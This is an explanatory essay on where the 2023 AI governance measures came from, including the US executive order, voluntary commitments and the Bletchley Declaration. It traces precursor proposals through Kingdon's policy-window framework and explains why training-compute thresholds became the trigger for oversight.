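# Where the AI governance measures of 2023 came from

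## What governments adopted in 2023 and how an idea's origin can be traced

In 2023, governments adopted some of the first rules, institutions and pledges aimed specifically at the most capable AI systems. Between July and November, the United States government obtained safety promises from leading AI companies and then ordered developers to report on their largest models. The United Kingdom set up a public body to test such models, and 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on their risks. Leading companies began to publish their own safety policies. Researchers, officials and company staff had discussed versions of most of these ideas earlier, some for years. The influence of that earlier work on what governments did is harder to establish and differs from measure to measure.

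Three terms recur in the documents of the period. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but had stopped being one well before 2026. A developer trains such a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well, and *training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have decimals.

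A rule that applies only above a stated amount of training compute has a *compute threshold*. The American order of October 2023 required developers to report above 10^26 operations. That amount is measured in FLOP, which newspapers often confuse with FLOP/s, the speed in operations per second. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s would need 10^11 seconds, about 3,200 years, to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips at full speed would need about 116 days.

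### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot open to the public |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a much stronger model |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement that puts the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign it |
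| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first responsible scaling policy, a promise to match safeguards to measured dangerous abilities |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with its reporting rule; the G7 governments publish a code of conduct for AI developers |
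| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments meet at Bletchley Park in England and issue the Bletchley Declaration; Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models |

The entries in the table span eleven months, and none of the government measures went through a legislature. Presidents and ministers issued them, or companies agreed to them. The European Union's AI Act, which needed legislative approval, was proposed in 2021 and reached political agreement only in December 2023.

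Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, writes that the release of ChatGPT gave organisations worried about frontier AI a chance for lasting political gains, and that they worked hard to use it. Two years later, he thought the opportunity had been too small for people's ambitions. Britain's commitments had mostly survived a change of government, but the American executive order was in danger, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

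### Kingdon's streams and Friedman's crises

The phrase "policy window" comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who published *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* in 1984. He wanted to know why officials take up some subjects and neglect others. His evidence, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, included 247 interviews from 1976 to 1979 with people in and around the federal government who dealt with health and transport. Kingdon concluded that noticing a problem, drawing up options and choosing among them are activities that run separately, in what he called streams, and can happen in any order.

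In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should act on. This can happen because of a worsening statistic, trouble with an existing programme, or a "focusing event" such as a disaster or a powerful symbol. Cairney and Zahariadis stress in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016) that attention has little to do with any objective measure of importance. Even a major event may not hold people's attention unless it confirms a worry they already had.

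Proposals develop elsewhere, among researchers, congressional staff, civil servants and interest-group analysts. Kingdon compared this policy stream to the "primeval soup" of biology. In an extract on the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* page, he describes specialists trying out ideas over lunch, in papers, at hearings and in draft bills, then amending them and trying again, often for years. A proposal has a better chance if it looks workable, fits the specialists' values, costs a tolerable amount and might be acceptable to the public and elected politicians. Most of the resulting proposals recombine familiar ideas. Kingdon therefore rated entrepreneurs, "who broker people and ideas", above inventors, in a passage that the blog post *Political Change Part 3* (2008) quotes.

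The politics stream consists of elections, changes of staff, shifts in the national mood and pressure from organised interests. People in it bargain for support, while specialists mostly try to persuade each other.

A window opens when the streams meet, and someone has to join them. Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs do this by keeping a favoured solution ready and attaching it to whatever problem has officials' attention. They prepare it in advance because attention shifts faster than a proposal can be drafted. Cairney and Zahariadis write that most windows close before anyone exploits them. Kingdon later gave the example of President Clinton's 1993 health care initiative, where the problem was prominent and the politics favourable but specialists had not settled on a proposal. The plan got onto the agenda but struggled to get further. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026)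 also distinguishes reaching the agenda from being adopted, and uses "adoption" only when a government selects an idea from among its rivals and formally makes it policy.

*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) applies Kingdon's framework to 63 US federal AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020, before ChatGPT. The documents often mentioned ethics in general statements, but the events and statistics they cited were overwhelmingly about economic benefits and geopolitical rivalry, and the ethical passages often led to no specific policy. Schiff tentatively suggests that such policies may not have been technically feasible or may have clashed with prevailing values. If so, the federal government had already accepted that AI raised social concerns but had too few proposals it could carry out.

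The economist Milton Friedman wrote in a preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change, and that what people then do depends "on the ideas that are lying around". The forum essay *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* applies this to AI policy in Washington. It reports that officials there are easy to meet, often agree, and then wait for an opportunity to act.

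Of the two claims in Friedman's remark, the one about ideas has better support. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a newsletter essay on AI policy, collects three American cases. Congress based the 2008 bank rescue largely on a short Treasury proposal written before the crash. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed within weeks of the attacks of September 2001, adopted earlier surveillance proposals that had lacked political support. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew heavily on recommendations that a federal commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack was discovered. The essay concedes that all three laws came out of relationships inside government. An outside group's paper may go years without anyone in office using it.

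The claim that only crises bring change is much weaker. Australia floated its dollar in 1983 and then cut tariffs without an emergency, and Colombia opened its trade and financial markets in 1990 without a collapse. Both examples come from the newsletter essay *Reform Windows Are Made, Not Found*, which also points out that when a crisis produces no reform, a believer in the theory can always answer that the crisis was not bad enough.

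Economists have tried to test whether crises lead to reform. Easterly and Drazen (2001), in *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, found that countries did better after extremely high inflation than after moderately high inflation, which fits the idea that real disaster forces a change of course. They found the same pattern for gaps between official and black-market exchange rates, but not for budget deficits, current account deficits or shrinking income per person. Mahmalat and Curran (2018), in a survey also titled *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, object to defining a crisis by a fixed economic threshold, because reform depends on how people perceive the crisis and the downsides of acting. Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026), who look at public policy more widely in *Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change*, call crisis-driven change "neither uniform nor inevitable";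 some crises lead only to symbolic gestures or to no change.

The year 2023 doesn't fit Friedman's theory well, because a product had become famous but no AI disaster had happened. Leicht notes that the policy window opened before most of the seriously harmful abilities had appeared. Counting that spring's alarm as a perceived crisis would make the definition so loose that almost no counterexample could count against the theory. Kingdon's account doesn't require a catastrophe, since a striking symbol or a new administration can also open a window.

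Its own weakness is that people use it carelessly. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, counted 3,459 English-language journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon or the framework's standard summaries. Only 334 met its test for actually applying the framework, and an earlier review had criticized scholars for sharing Kingdon's vocabulary without agreeing on definitions. It is easy to reason in a circle, concluding that the window must have been open because a measure passed. A narrower definition helps a little. If a policy window is a short period when attention, politics and an available proposal together allow a new measure to pass, it can be open for one proposal and shut for another in the same week. One can also check whether a proposal was available in documents written beforehand.

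### Four tests of readiness

Kingdon's conditions for a proposal's survival are both practical and political. *Readiness* covers only the practical side: how far a proposal, when the policy window opened, had text, legal authority, a way to measure compliance and a body able to run it.

Written text means words that an official could put into an order, a bill or a pledge with modest editing. An article urging governments to regulate AI does not count, however persuasive it is. The health reformers of 1993 in effect had no such text either, because they had too many plans and had not agreed on one.

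Legal authority means an existing power that lets officials act without a new law. The American reporting rule rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from companies. Voluntary commitments do not need legal authority because the companies consent to them, but for the same reason they are hard to enforce.

A way to measure compliance lets an outsider tell whether a company has followed a rule. Engineers can estimate how many operations a training run used, but nobody can check whether a company has met a duty to make a model "safe" until someone specifies a test and a passing mark.

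The last test is whether a body exists with the staff, money and technical skill to run the measure. Leicht thinks advocates should have put more of their effort into creating such bodies. He argues that new AI safety institutes met far less resistance than binding regulation and could build expertise and credibility for the next window. This is one policy specialist's judgement, made before the American institute lost much of its original mission, but it explains why a government might create the body before settling the rules.

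A declaration requires little beyond a text and signatures, while a licensing system requires all four of these things. Even a proposal that is ready can fail. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the largest models, had a finished legal text and had passed the state legislature, but the governor vetoed it. In Leicht's account, the fight left behind an organised opposition to AI safety policy.

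### What counts as evidence of an origin

The best evidence that a measure came from a particular source is a specific match with a dated earlier text, such as the same number, the same unusual phrase or the same items in the same order. The more arbitrary the matching detail, the stronger the evidence. If two documents both set a threshold of 3.7 × 10^25 operations, the number in one almost certainly came from the other, or both came from a third document. A shared power of ten is much weaker evidence, because people pick round numbers independently.

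Participants' testimony comes next. Someone who sat in the drafting meetings knows things that no document records. But memories fade, advocates and their funders gain from taking credit, and officials may prefer to present a measure as their own work. An account is more trustworthy if the speaker gave it soon after the event or gains nothing from it, or if someone with a different employer confirms it.

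Shared personnel is even weaker evidence. If someone who wrote a proposal later joins the office that issues a similar rule, that person could have brought the idea into government, but did not necessarily do so, since people change their minds in new jobs and have colleagues and superiors to satisfy. The evidence is much stronger when several kinds coincide, as with the cyberattack law of 2022. The commission had published its recommendations before the hack, and its members included sitting legislators who could bring them to Congress.

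Resemblance alone is the weakest evidence of where an idea came from. Requiring tests before a product goes on sale is a familiar idea from medicines and aircraft, and two people can apply it to AI without knowing of each other. Kingdon's point about recombination weakens this evidence further, because if most proposals consist of familiar parts, nearly every proposal will resemble several others.

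An earlier date alone is therefore weak evidence that one text influenced another. Suppose a think tank publishes a plan in April and a government announces something similar in October. Officials may have read the plan. Or they may have begun drafting in February, and the think tank may have written its plan after hearing what they wanted. Both may also have borrowed from an older rule in another industry. The dates do rule out that the plan copied the announcement.

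Kingdon doubted that an idea's origin can be traced. He argued that ideas come from many places and that the search never ends, because every source has an earlier one behind it. This is a good objection to looking for the first person who had an idea, but a weaker one to asking which text, institution or person supplied the version a government adopted, and what officials changed before issuing it. That search can stop at the earliest document containing the feature in question, such as a number or a clause, even if the general idea is decades older.

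Another risk of studying only adopted measures is that a historian will always find earlier work behind them, because every adopted measure has some precursor. The historian must also compare them with proposals that were prepared in advance but failed. In 2023 people discussed two of these at length: international verification, meaning ways for countries to check that others are keeping an AI agreement, and legal liability for catastrophic harm.

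## The proposals available in spring 2023

On 17 April 2023, a month after the release of GPT-4, Luke Muehlhauser published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, a list of measures that he guessed would reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. He published it because many people had been asking him for policy ideas. Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety and policy work, and sat unpaid on the board of Anthropic, one of the companies his ideas would have regulated.

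He cautioned that the opinions were his own and not his employer's, that any of the policies might do more harm than good, and that none of the ideas was original to him. Experts had begun drafting details for most of the twelve, but to his knowledge none was detailed enough to implement immediately, so by his own account none passed the first test of readiness, a usable text.

The table compares Muehlhauser's ideas with the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), signed about six months later, to show how far the ideas had advanced in American policy by the end of the year. "Weaker" means that the order did only part of what Muehlhauser wanted, or something milder in the same area.

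| Muehlhauser's idea | By end of 2023 | What the order contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Export controls on frontier models, with some limits on remote access | Absent | A public consultation on models whose weights anyone can download |
| 2. Security features on advanced chips, for monitoring or remote shutdown | Absent | Nothing |
| 3. Tracking of advanced chips and licences for large clusters of them | Weaker | Owners report the location and computing power of large clusters; no licences |
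| 4. Tracking and licensing of frontier model development | Weaker | Developers report their training activities and plans; no licences |
| 5. Strict information security requirements for frontier models | Weaker | Developers report their security measures; no minimum standard |
| 6. Strict safety testing, some of it by an independent auditor | Weaker | Developers report test results; no auditor |
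| 7. Funding for specified kinds of safety research | Weaker | The Department of Energy develops evaluation tools and test facilities |
| 8. Funding for defensive information security research | Weaker | Pilot projects that use AI to find and fix flaws in government software |
| 9. A narrow antitrust exemption for work on safety and security | Absent | Instructions to promote competition and stop unlawful collusion |
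| 10. Mandatory reporting of certain AI incidents | Weaker | A plan for tracking clinical errors caused by AI in health care |
| 11. Clearer liability for developers whose AI causes harm | Absent | Nothing |
| 12. Means of rapidly shutting down large clusters and training runs | Absent | Nothing |

The order adopted none of the twelve in full. Seven appear in weaker form and five are missing, though a stricter count could treat two of those seven as missing too, and perhaps a third, on safety research. Muehlhauser wanted security research mainly to stop dangerous models from spreading, whereas the order's pilot projects were for protecting the government's own software. He also wanted regulators to hear about accidents and near misses with AI in general, as they do in aviation, but the order's incident scheme covers only harm to patients and others in health care.

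The ideas on clusters, model development, security and testing were more plausibly adopted in part, but the order weakened all four. Muehlhauser wanted companies to obtain a licence or meet a standard, whereas the order required them to tell the government what they were doing. A developer had to describe how it protected its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the order set no minimum standard for that protection. Until the government issued testing guidance, the developer also had to hand over the results of any tests it had run for certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model's ability to copy itself. A developer that had run no such tests would have had nothing to report. The July commitments to test models before release were voluntary.

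Muehlhauser had argued that licensing frontier models would let the government see potentially dangerous development and give it more control over the spread of the results. The order provided some of that visibility but almost none of the control. This is most likely because the Defense Production Act let the government demand information, but a general licensing system would probably have needed a new law from Congress.

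The order also gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to launch a pilot of a national research cloud, meaning publicly funded computing power for researchers. Muehlhauser had deliberately left this out of his proposals. He guessed that it would be unhelpful because it would speed up AI research and let more people train dangerously large models. The order also contains a long section on visas for AI specialists, a policy he was unsure about. Its drafters plainly had aims besides preventing catastrophe, and for the research cloud they were following the recommendations of a federal task force.

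The overlap does not show that anyone in the White House used Muehlhauser's list. The drafters could have found the same ideas where he did, and the two documents share no distinctive number or phrase.

### Databases and reading lists

A much larger collection existed, but few people could read it. Abi Olvera, working with the think tank Rethink Priorities, gathered 443 ideas between mid-2022 and early 2023 from private Google Docs, correspondence, public reports and another group's database. She focused on ideas the United States might carry out within five to ten years. The number of separate ideas is somewhat lower than 443 because she kept some near-duplicates that differed in wording or detail.

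Each entry could carry ratings, from very low to very high, for impact, feasibility, specificity and confidence in the impact rating. Users could also filter entries by federal agency before meeting with one. One preset view showed ideas that looked promising but lacked specificity or confidence, so that researchers could work on them. Olvera warned that most of the ratings were quick guesses, that she had made most of the choices without a second reviewer, and that no column recorded the harm a policy might do.

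People had to apply for access, and preference went to those at institutions focused on existential risk. Olvera asked users not to describe the contents in detail in the mainstream media, citing privacy, public relations and the danger that someone would act on a bad idea. These reasons are understandable, but the restrictions made the database less useful to an official who wanted a proposal quickly. The database also arrived late. It probably launched in early summer, since Rethink Priorities' *Project proposal* page lists the announcement between a June 2023 overview and a note on the July company commitments.

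Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI policy ideas* (2023) was a public reading list on the forum LessWrong. LessWrong's *AI Governance* page dates it to 17 April, the day of Muehlhauser's post, and a companion list of ideas for AI companies followed a week later. Stein-Perlman sorted several dozen sources into lists of proposals, powers governments already had, general principles and individual ideas. He said he had not even skimmed all the papers on individual ideas. He thought international agreements were particularly important and neglected, and had found little good material on them. Stein-Perlman added a note on the day Biden signed the order, saying that he had not updated the list for months and that a lot of new work had appeared.

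The first entry on the list is *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and a large group of co-authors. They were concerned that outsiders had no good way to check what AI developers said about their own systems. They proposed several remedies, including third-party audits, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), shared records of incidents and more precise measurement of the computing power a project uses. Ideas similar to Muehlhauser's on auditing and incident reporting had therefore been in print for three years.

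The Future of Life Institute followed its March open letter with *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which called for third-party audits, regulation of access to computing power, national AI agencies and liability for harm caused by AI, among other things. Much of this overlaps with Muehlhauser's list, although he did not ask for a pause. People who disagreed about a pause could apparently agree on many of the policies.

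### What the government had already written

Federal agencies had produced documents of their own, mostly about harms that AI was already causing. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. It sets out non-binding principles on matters such as discrimination, privacy and people's right to know when an automated system is making a decision about them. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, released its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems.

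In the order, the Biden administration told the budget office to set minimum practices for federal uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. It said that some of these practices, including consulting the public, checking data quality, reducing discrimination and letting people appeal to a human, came from the Blueprint and the NIST framework. It also asked NIST for a companion to the framework on generative AI, and told officials to use the framework in security guidelines for critical infrastructure and in work on international standards.

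An explicit citation is much better evidence of origin than the loose resemblance between the order and Muehlhauser's list. Such a citation is also to be expected, since governments readily cite themselves. The practices taken from the Blueprint apply to how federal agencies use AI, not to how companies train frontier models, and neither document contained much about frontier training for the drafters to copy.

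Some outside groups wrote proposals that officials could use more easily. The Federation of American Scientists' *Six Policy Ideas for the National AI Strategy*, a response to a White House consultation that opened in May 2023, usually named the agency that should act and sometimes the law that would let it. It proposed that the Federal Trade Commission enforce risk assessments of frontier models before release, under its existing power against unfair or deceptive business practices. It recommended that the Department of Homeland Security run a database of AI incidents, and cited the 2002 law that the federation believed allowed this. It also recommended that the National Science Foundation put more of its $800 million annual AI budget into "trustworthy AI", which by the federation's rough estimate received 10 to 15% of the foundation's AI grants.

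Naming an agency in a proposal evidently did not guarantee its adoption. The order contains neither the enforced risk assessments nor the general incident database. It does address two smaller subjects on the federation's list, but with different remedies. The federation wanted AI security standards added to FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, but the order mainly told officials to prioritise generative AI for approval. The federation also wanted an easier way to waive the rule that sends some visiting researchers home for two years, but the order told the State Department to consider changing which skills and countries the rule covers.

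### Did researchers have concrete requests?

People who worked on AI governance disagreed about how prepared their field had been. Some said that until recently it had hardly anything to ask governments for. Muehlhauser gives this view some support. He recalled that about two years earlier he had written that it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. By this account, researchers first had to understand the problem and were only just ready to recommend anything.

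Others thought that researchers were mostly sharing ideas they already had, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had suddenly made officials want suggestions. The dates support this account. Olvera began collecting in mid-2022, months before ChatGPT, and much of her material came from documents that people had kept private. Stein-Perlman's list includes papers from 2021 on government monitoring of AI development, a new agency to regulate advanced AI, and antitrust law. *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), a literature review, warns that a significant portion of the field's work was unpublished and estimates that the review captures at best about 70% of the research on many questions. A count of published proposals would therefore understate how much work the field had done.

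According to the same review, however, more organised work had gone into describing the problem than into drafting concrete proposals. The best evidence of what this meant in practice comes from Akash Wasil, who had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023 while working with the Center for AI Safety. In Akash and hath's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (2023), he recalls that the staff were open-minded and keen to learn, and that some needed to know what a large language model was. Many asked whether he had draft legislation, especially for the licensing system he was describing. He had none, only a response to a government consultation, which grew to more than 20 pages. The vast majority of the governance specialists he had asked for advice beforehand had never spoken to congressional staff.

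This is one man's recollection, published that December, but it is more believable because it reflects poorly on his own preparation. It also suggests that the two camps partly meant different things by "concrete". Researchers had specific ideas well before 2023, such as licensing and outside audits, but few had text specifying who would issue the licence, under what power and with what penalty.

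Wasil later helped draft legislation for the Center for AI Policy, a new advocacy group in Washington. *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk* reports that Jason Green-Lowe and Jakub Kraus of the center met more than 50 staffers and worked on a model bill. In drafting, the group had to answer questions that a research paper can skip, and people kept asking which department would house its proposed office. NIST seemed a natural candidate, but the group learned that NIST was not a regulator and did not want to enforce AI safety rules. The group concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office.

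In 2025 someone who had worked on that bill argued that many AI policies had become "orphaned", meaning that researchers had proposed them but nobody had written them up properly and taken them to people with the power to act. The same person attributed this to a field with at least three researchers for every advocate, and gave eleven examples. Researchers had suggested an antitrust waiver for safety talks in 2021, for instance, but apparently nobody had drafted the letter for the Justice Department to sign. Most states lacked model language on strict liability, and papers on monitoring features for chips gave no concrete estimates of cost or development time. The order covered none of these three subjects, though all were on Muehlhauser's list.

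An advocate made the case for more advocacy. A reasonable objection was that some ideas prove useless or harmful on closer inspection, so a healthy field should propose many more policies than it drafts. The reply was that having an idea takes much less effort than drafting it, and that a field that spends most of its time on ideas has the balance wrong.

Finished bills would not have been enough in 2023 either. After visiting congressional offices, Wasil thought that Congress seldom passes anything, and only about a tenth of those offices were considering a leading role in AI legislation. The executive branch was the part of the government that acted that year, and its lawyers could write their own text. They needed a rule that existing law allowed and a quantity that a company could measure and report.

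## Why training compute became the trigger for oversight

The drafters of the American order chose training compute as the trigger for oversight. Researchers had been writing since at least 2018 about computing power as something governments could measure or restrict, although the early papers concerned other policies and proposed no threshold.

Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, complained that most writing on AI and society, including a 2016 White House report, mentioned computing power only as something that had made recent breakthroughs possible. He thought governments could use export controls, trade policy and industrial policy to influence access to computing power, because chip production is more centralised than software or data, authorities can monitor it more easily, and companies have more trouble evading the rules. Hwang also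 warned that this opportunity might not last, because new methods could reduce the need for computing power, and anyone worried about their supply of chips would have a reason to develop such methods.

Two months later, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the number of operations used to train well-known AI systems. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. It argued that algorithms and data were hard to track, but that compute was "unusually quantifiable". It advised policymakers to consider increasing funding for academic research. Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (2019) pointed out that people took the trend as a sign that extremely capable systems would arrive sooner, but that the same data could support the opposite conclusion. If recent results had needed that much extra computing,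 progress might slow once companies could no longer afford the increases.

The case became stronger in January 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published "scaling laws", formulas that describe how a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as its size, training data and compute grow. That summer Ben Buchanan, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, published *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*. In it he summed up modern AI in one sentence about data, algorithms and computing power, which he said covered everything policymakers needed to know. He joined the White House in 2021.

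In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments measure AI routinely, as they measure inflation. Compute was one item on a long list that included benchmark scores, datasets and harms from systems already in use. Officials would estimate it from published papers, and a footnote ruled out seeking privileged access to companies' internal information. The 2023 order went further by requiring companies to report on models they had not yet released. Jack Clark also links the paper to OpenAI's 2018 analysis, since OpenAI thanked him for his help with it. By 2021 he was at Anthropic.

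In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) extended OpenAI's measurements to more than 100 systems going back to the 1950s. They found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. That is about fourfold growth a year, compared with OpenAI's estimate of more than tenfold. Their estimate was a better basis for predicting how soon ordinary frontier models would exceed any fixed compute threshold.

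Nobody had yet explained in detail how an outsider could check a company's figures. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that software built into AI chips occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in the chips' memory. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and an inspector would test whether the recorded run could have produced the saved weights. Governments would track chip sales to prevent secret stockpiling. Shavit wrote that the scheme could support rules such as reporting requirements for large training runs, but described it as a high-level design with open technical problems. Manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which lacked the necessary security features. The American reporting rule relied instead on what companies told the government.

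In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which connected the measurement to legal duties. They proposed safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were building, and powers to enforce the standards. They discussed using a compute threshold to decide which models the rules should cover, and gave 10^26 FLOP as an example. The co-authors included Whittlestone, Shavit and Sara Hooker, who a year later became the best-known critic of compute thresholds.

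### Counting the operations

A common estimate of the compute needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. OpenAI's 2018 appendix counts in the same way, with two operations for each multiply-and-add and a factor of three for the forward and backward passes.

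GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

When a developer does not publish N or D, an outsider can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the fraction of their speed that the chips achieve in practice. OpenAI tried both methods on AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and the estimates differed by about 7%, but it warned that the chip-based method can easily be wrong by a factor of two. An error of that size matters little for GPT-3, which is far below any proposed threshold, but it could put a model close to a threshold on the wrong side of it.

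The table compares three models with the American threshold of 10^26 and the European Union's later threshold of 10^25. The research group Epoch AI estimated the figures for GPT-4 and Grok 3. The last row is a December 2024 forecast of what the data centres of 2026 and 2027 would make possible.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to 10^25 | Relative to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.15 × 10^23 | 3% | 0.3% |
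| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10^25 | 2 times | 20% |
| Grok 3 (2025) | about 4–5 × 10^26 | 40–50 times | 4–5 times |
| Largest runs possible with 2026–27 data centres | about 5 × 10^28 | 5,000 times | 500 times |

The American threshold was therefore about five times the estimate for the strongest public model of 2023, and a released model exceeded it in little more than a year. Training compute has grown unevenly since then. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model from earlier that year.

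### What made compute attractive to regulators

A regulator could count training operations without first settling what makes a model dangerous, which was still disputed in 2023. A developer can also estimate compute before a large run begins, because it has to reserve chips and choose the number of parameters and the amount of training data in advance, whereas testing a model's abilities requires at least a partly trained model.

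A rule based on training compute exempts small developers because they cannot afford enough computing power to reach its threshold. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy ten thousand fast chips for 116 days at full speed, or almost a year at the 33% efficiency that OpenAI assumed in 2018. Few companies could afford this in 2023, so officials could tell universities and start-ups that the rule would not apply to them.

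Chip supply was also concentrated. Taiwan's TSMC made more than 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A government that wanted to check or restrict large purchases would therefore have few suppliers to watch. Shortages have since given governments more leverage. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on how quickly companies can add computing power.

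Sastry, Heim and colleagues brought these arguments together in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that authorities can detect large collections of chips, deny chips to particular users and measure the computing done, and that the narrow supply chain helps them. The paper appeared in February 2024, after the order, but Shavit had cited it as concurrent work in 2023, so at least some specialists evidently knew the argument before it was published.

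### The chip rule of October 2022

Officials had already used a rule based on hardware in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China. A chip can usually perform more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones, so the department multiplied a chip's speed (in trillions of operations per second) by the length of the numbers in bits, and set the limit at 4,800.

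Nvidia's A100 chip shows why this works. It can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and the score is 4,992 either way:

312 × 16 = 624 × 8 = 4,992

The restriction applied only if the chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept the A100's processing speed but had slower connections. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* quotes the Commerce Department's later view that the chips still sold to China offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 the department dropped the connection test and added a measure of performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan said he would have used the 2023 density measure from the start.

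In the interview, recorded in late 2025, he also says that the scaling laws and GPT-3 had convinced him and several colleagues that computing power was decisive, and that they spent 2021 and 2022 getting the controls through government, before ChatGPT existed. Chris McGuire, another member of the group, recalls the same theory in CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*. Both men have an interest in presenting the policy as farsighted, but the publications of 2020 support them on the dates. The administration departed from some think-tank advice by restricting AI chips and chipmaking equipment together. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2020, had called for controls on the equipment first and described AI chips as "not yet a promising target".

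The export rule was based on a chip's speed, whereas a training threshold is based on the total computation used to train a model. The export rule was useful as a precedent mainly because it had shown that the government could write a technical limit for AI hardware, watch companies design products around it, and revise it about a year later. Buchanan was still advising the White House on AI when officials wrote the reporting rule, so that experience plausibly carried over, although his presence doesn't prove that it did.

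### Models that a threshold misses

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute required for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that pace had continued from October 2023, a developer in December 2026 could use about 4 × 10^24 operations to match a model trained with 10^26 at the start of that period, which is below both the American and European thresholds.

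Distillation can have a similar effect. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, and the small model acquires some of its abilities with much less compute. Whether the small model falls under a threshold then depends on whether the law also counts the compute used to train the larger one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines compute-saving techniques of this kind and recommends changes to the rules, so at least some of the problem comes from legal definitions that governments could tighten.

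Compute spent after training is a harder problem to fix. A model can often solve a difficult problem by generating a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so 100,000 tokens of reasoning require roughly 100 times as much compute as a 1,000-token answer, and none of it counts toward the training total. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were basing laws on pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, just as companies were turning to this kind of reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every threshold regime it compared still based duties on training compute, and that none based them on compute at the time of use.

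Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the broadest criticism in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimated how well anyone could predict which dangers appear at which scale. If governments used thresholds anyway, she wanted them to adjust the numbers as models changed and to combine compute with other measures of risk.

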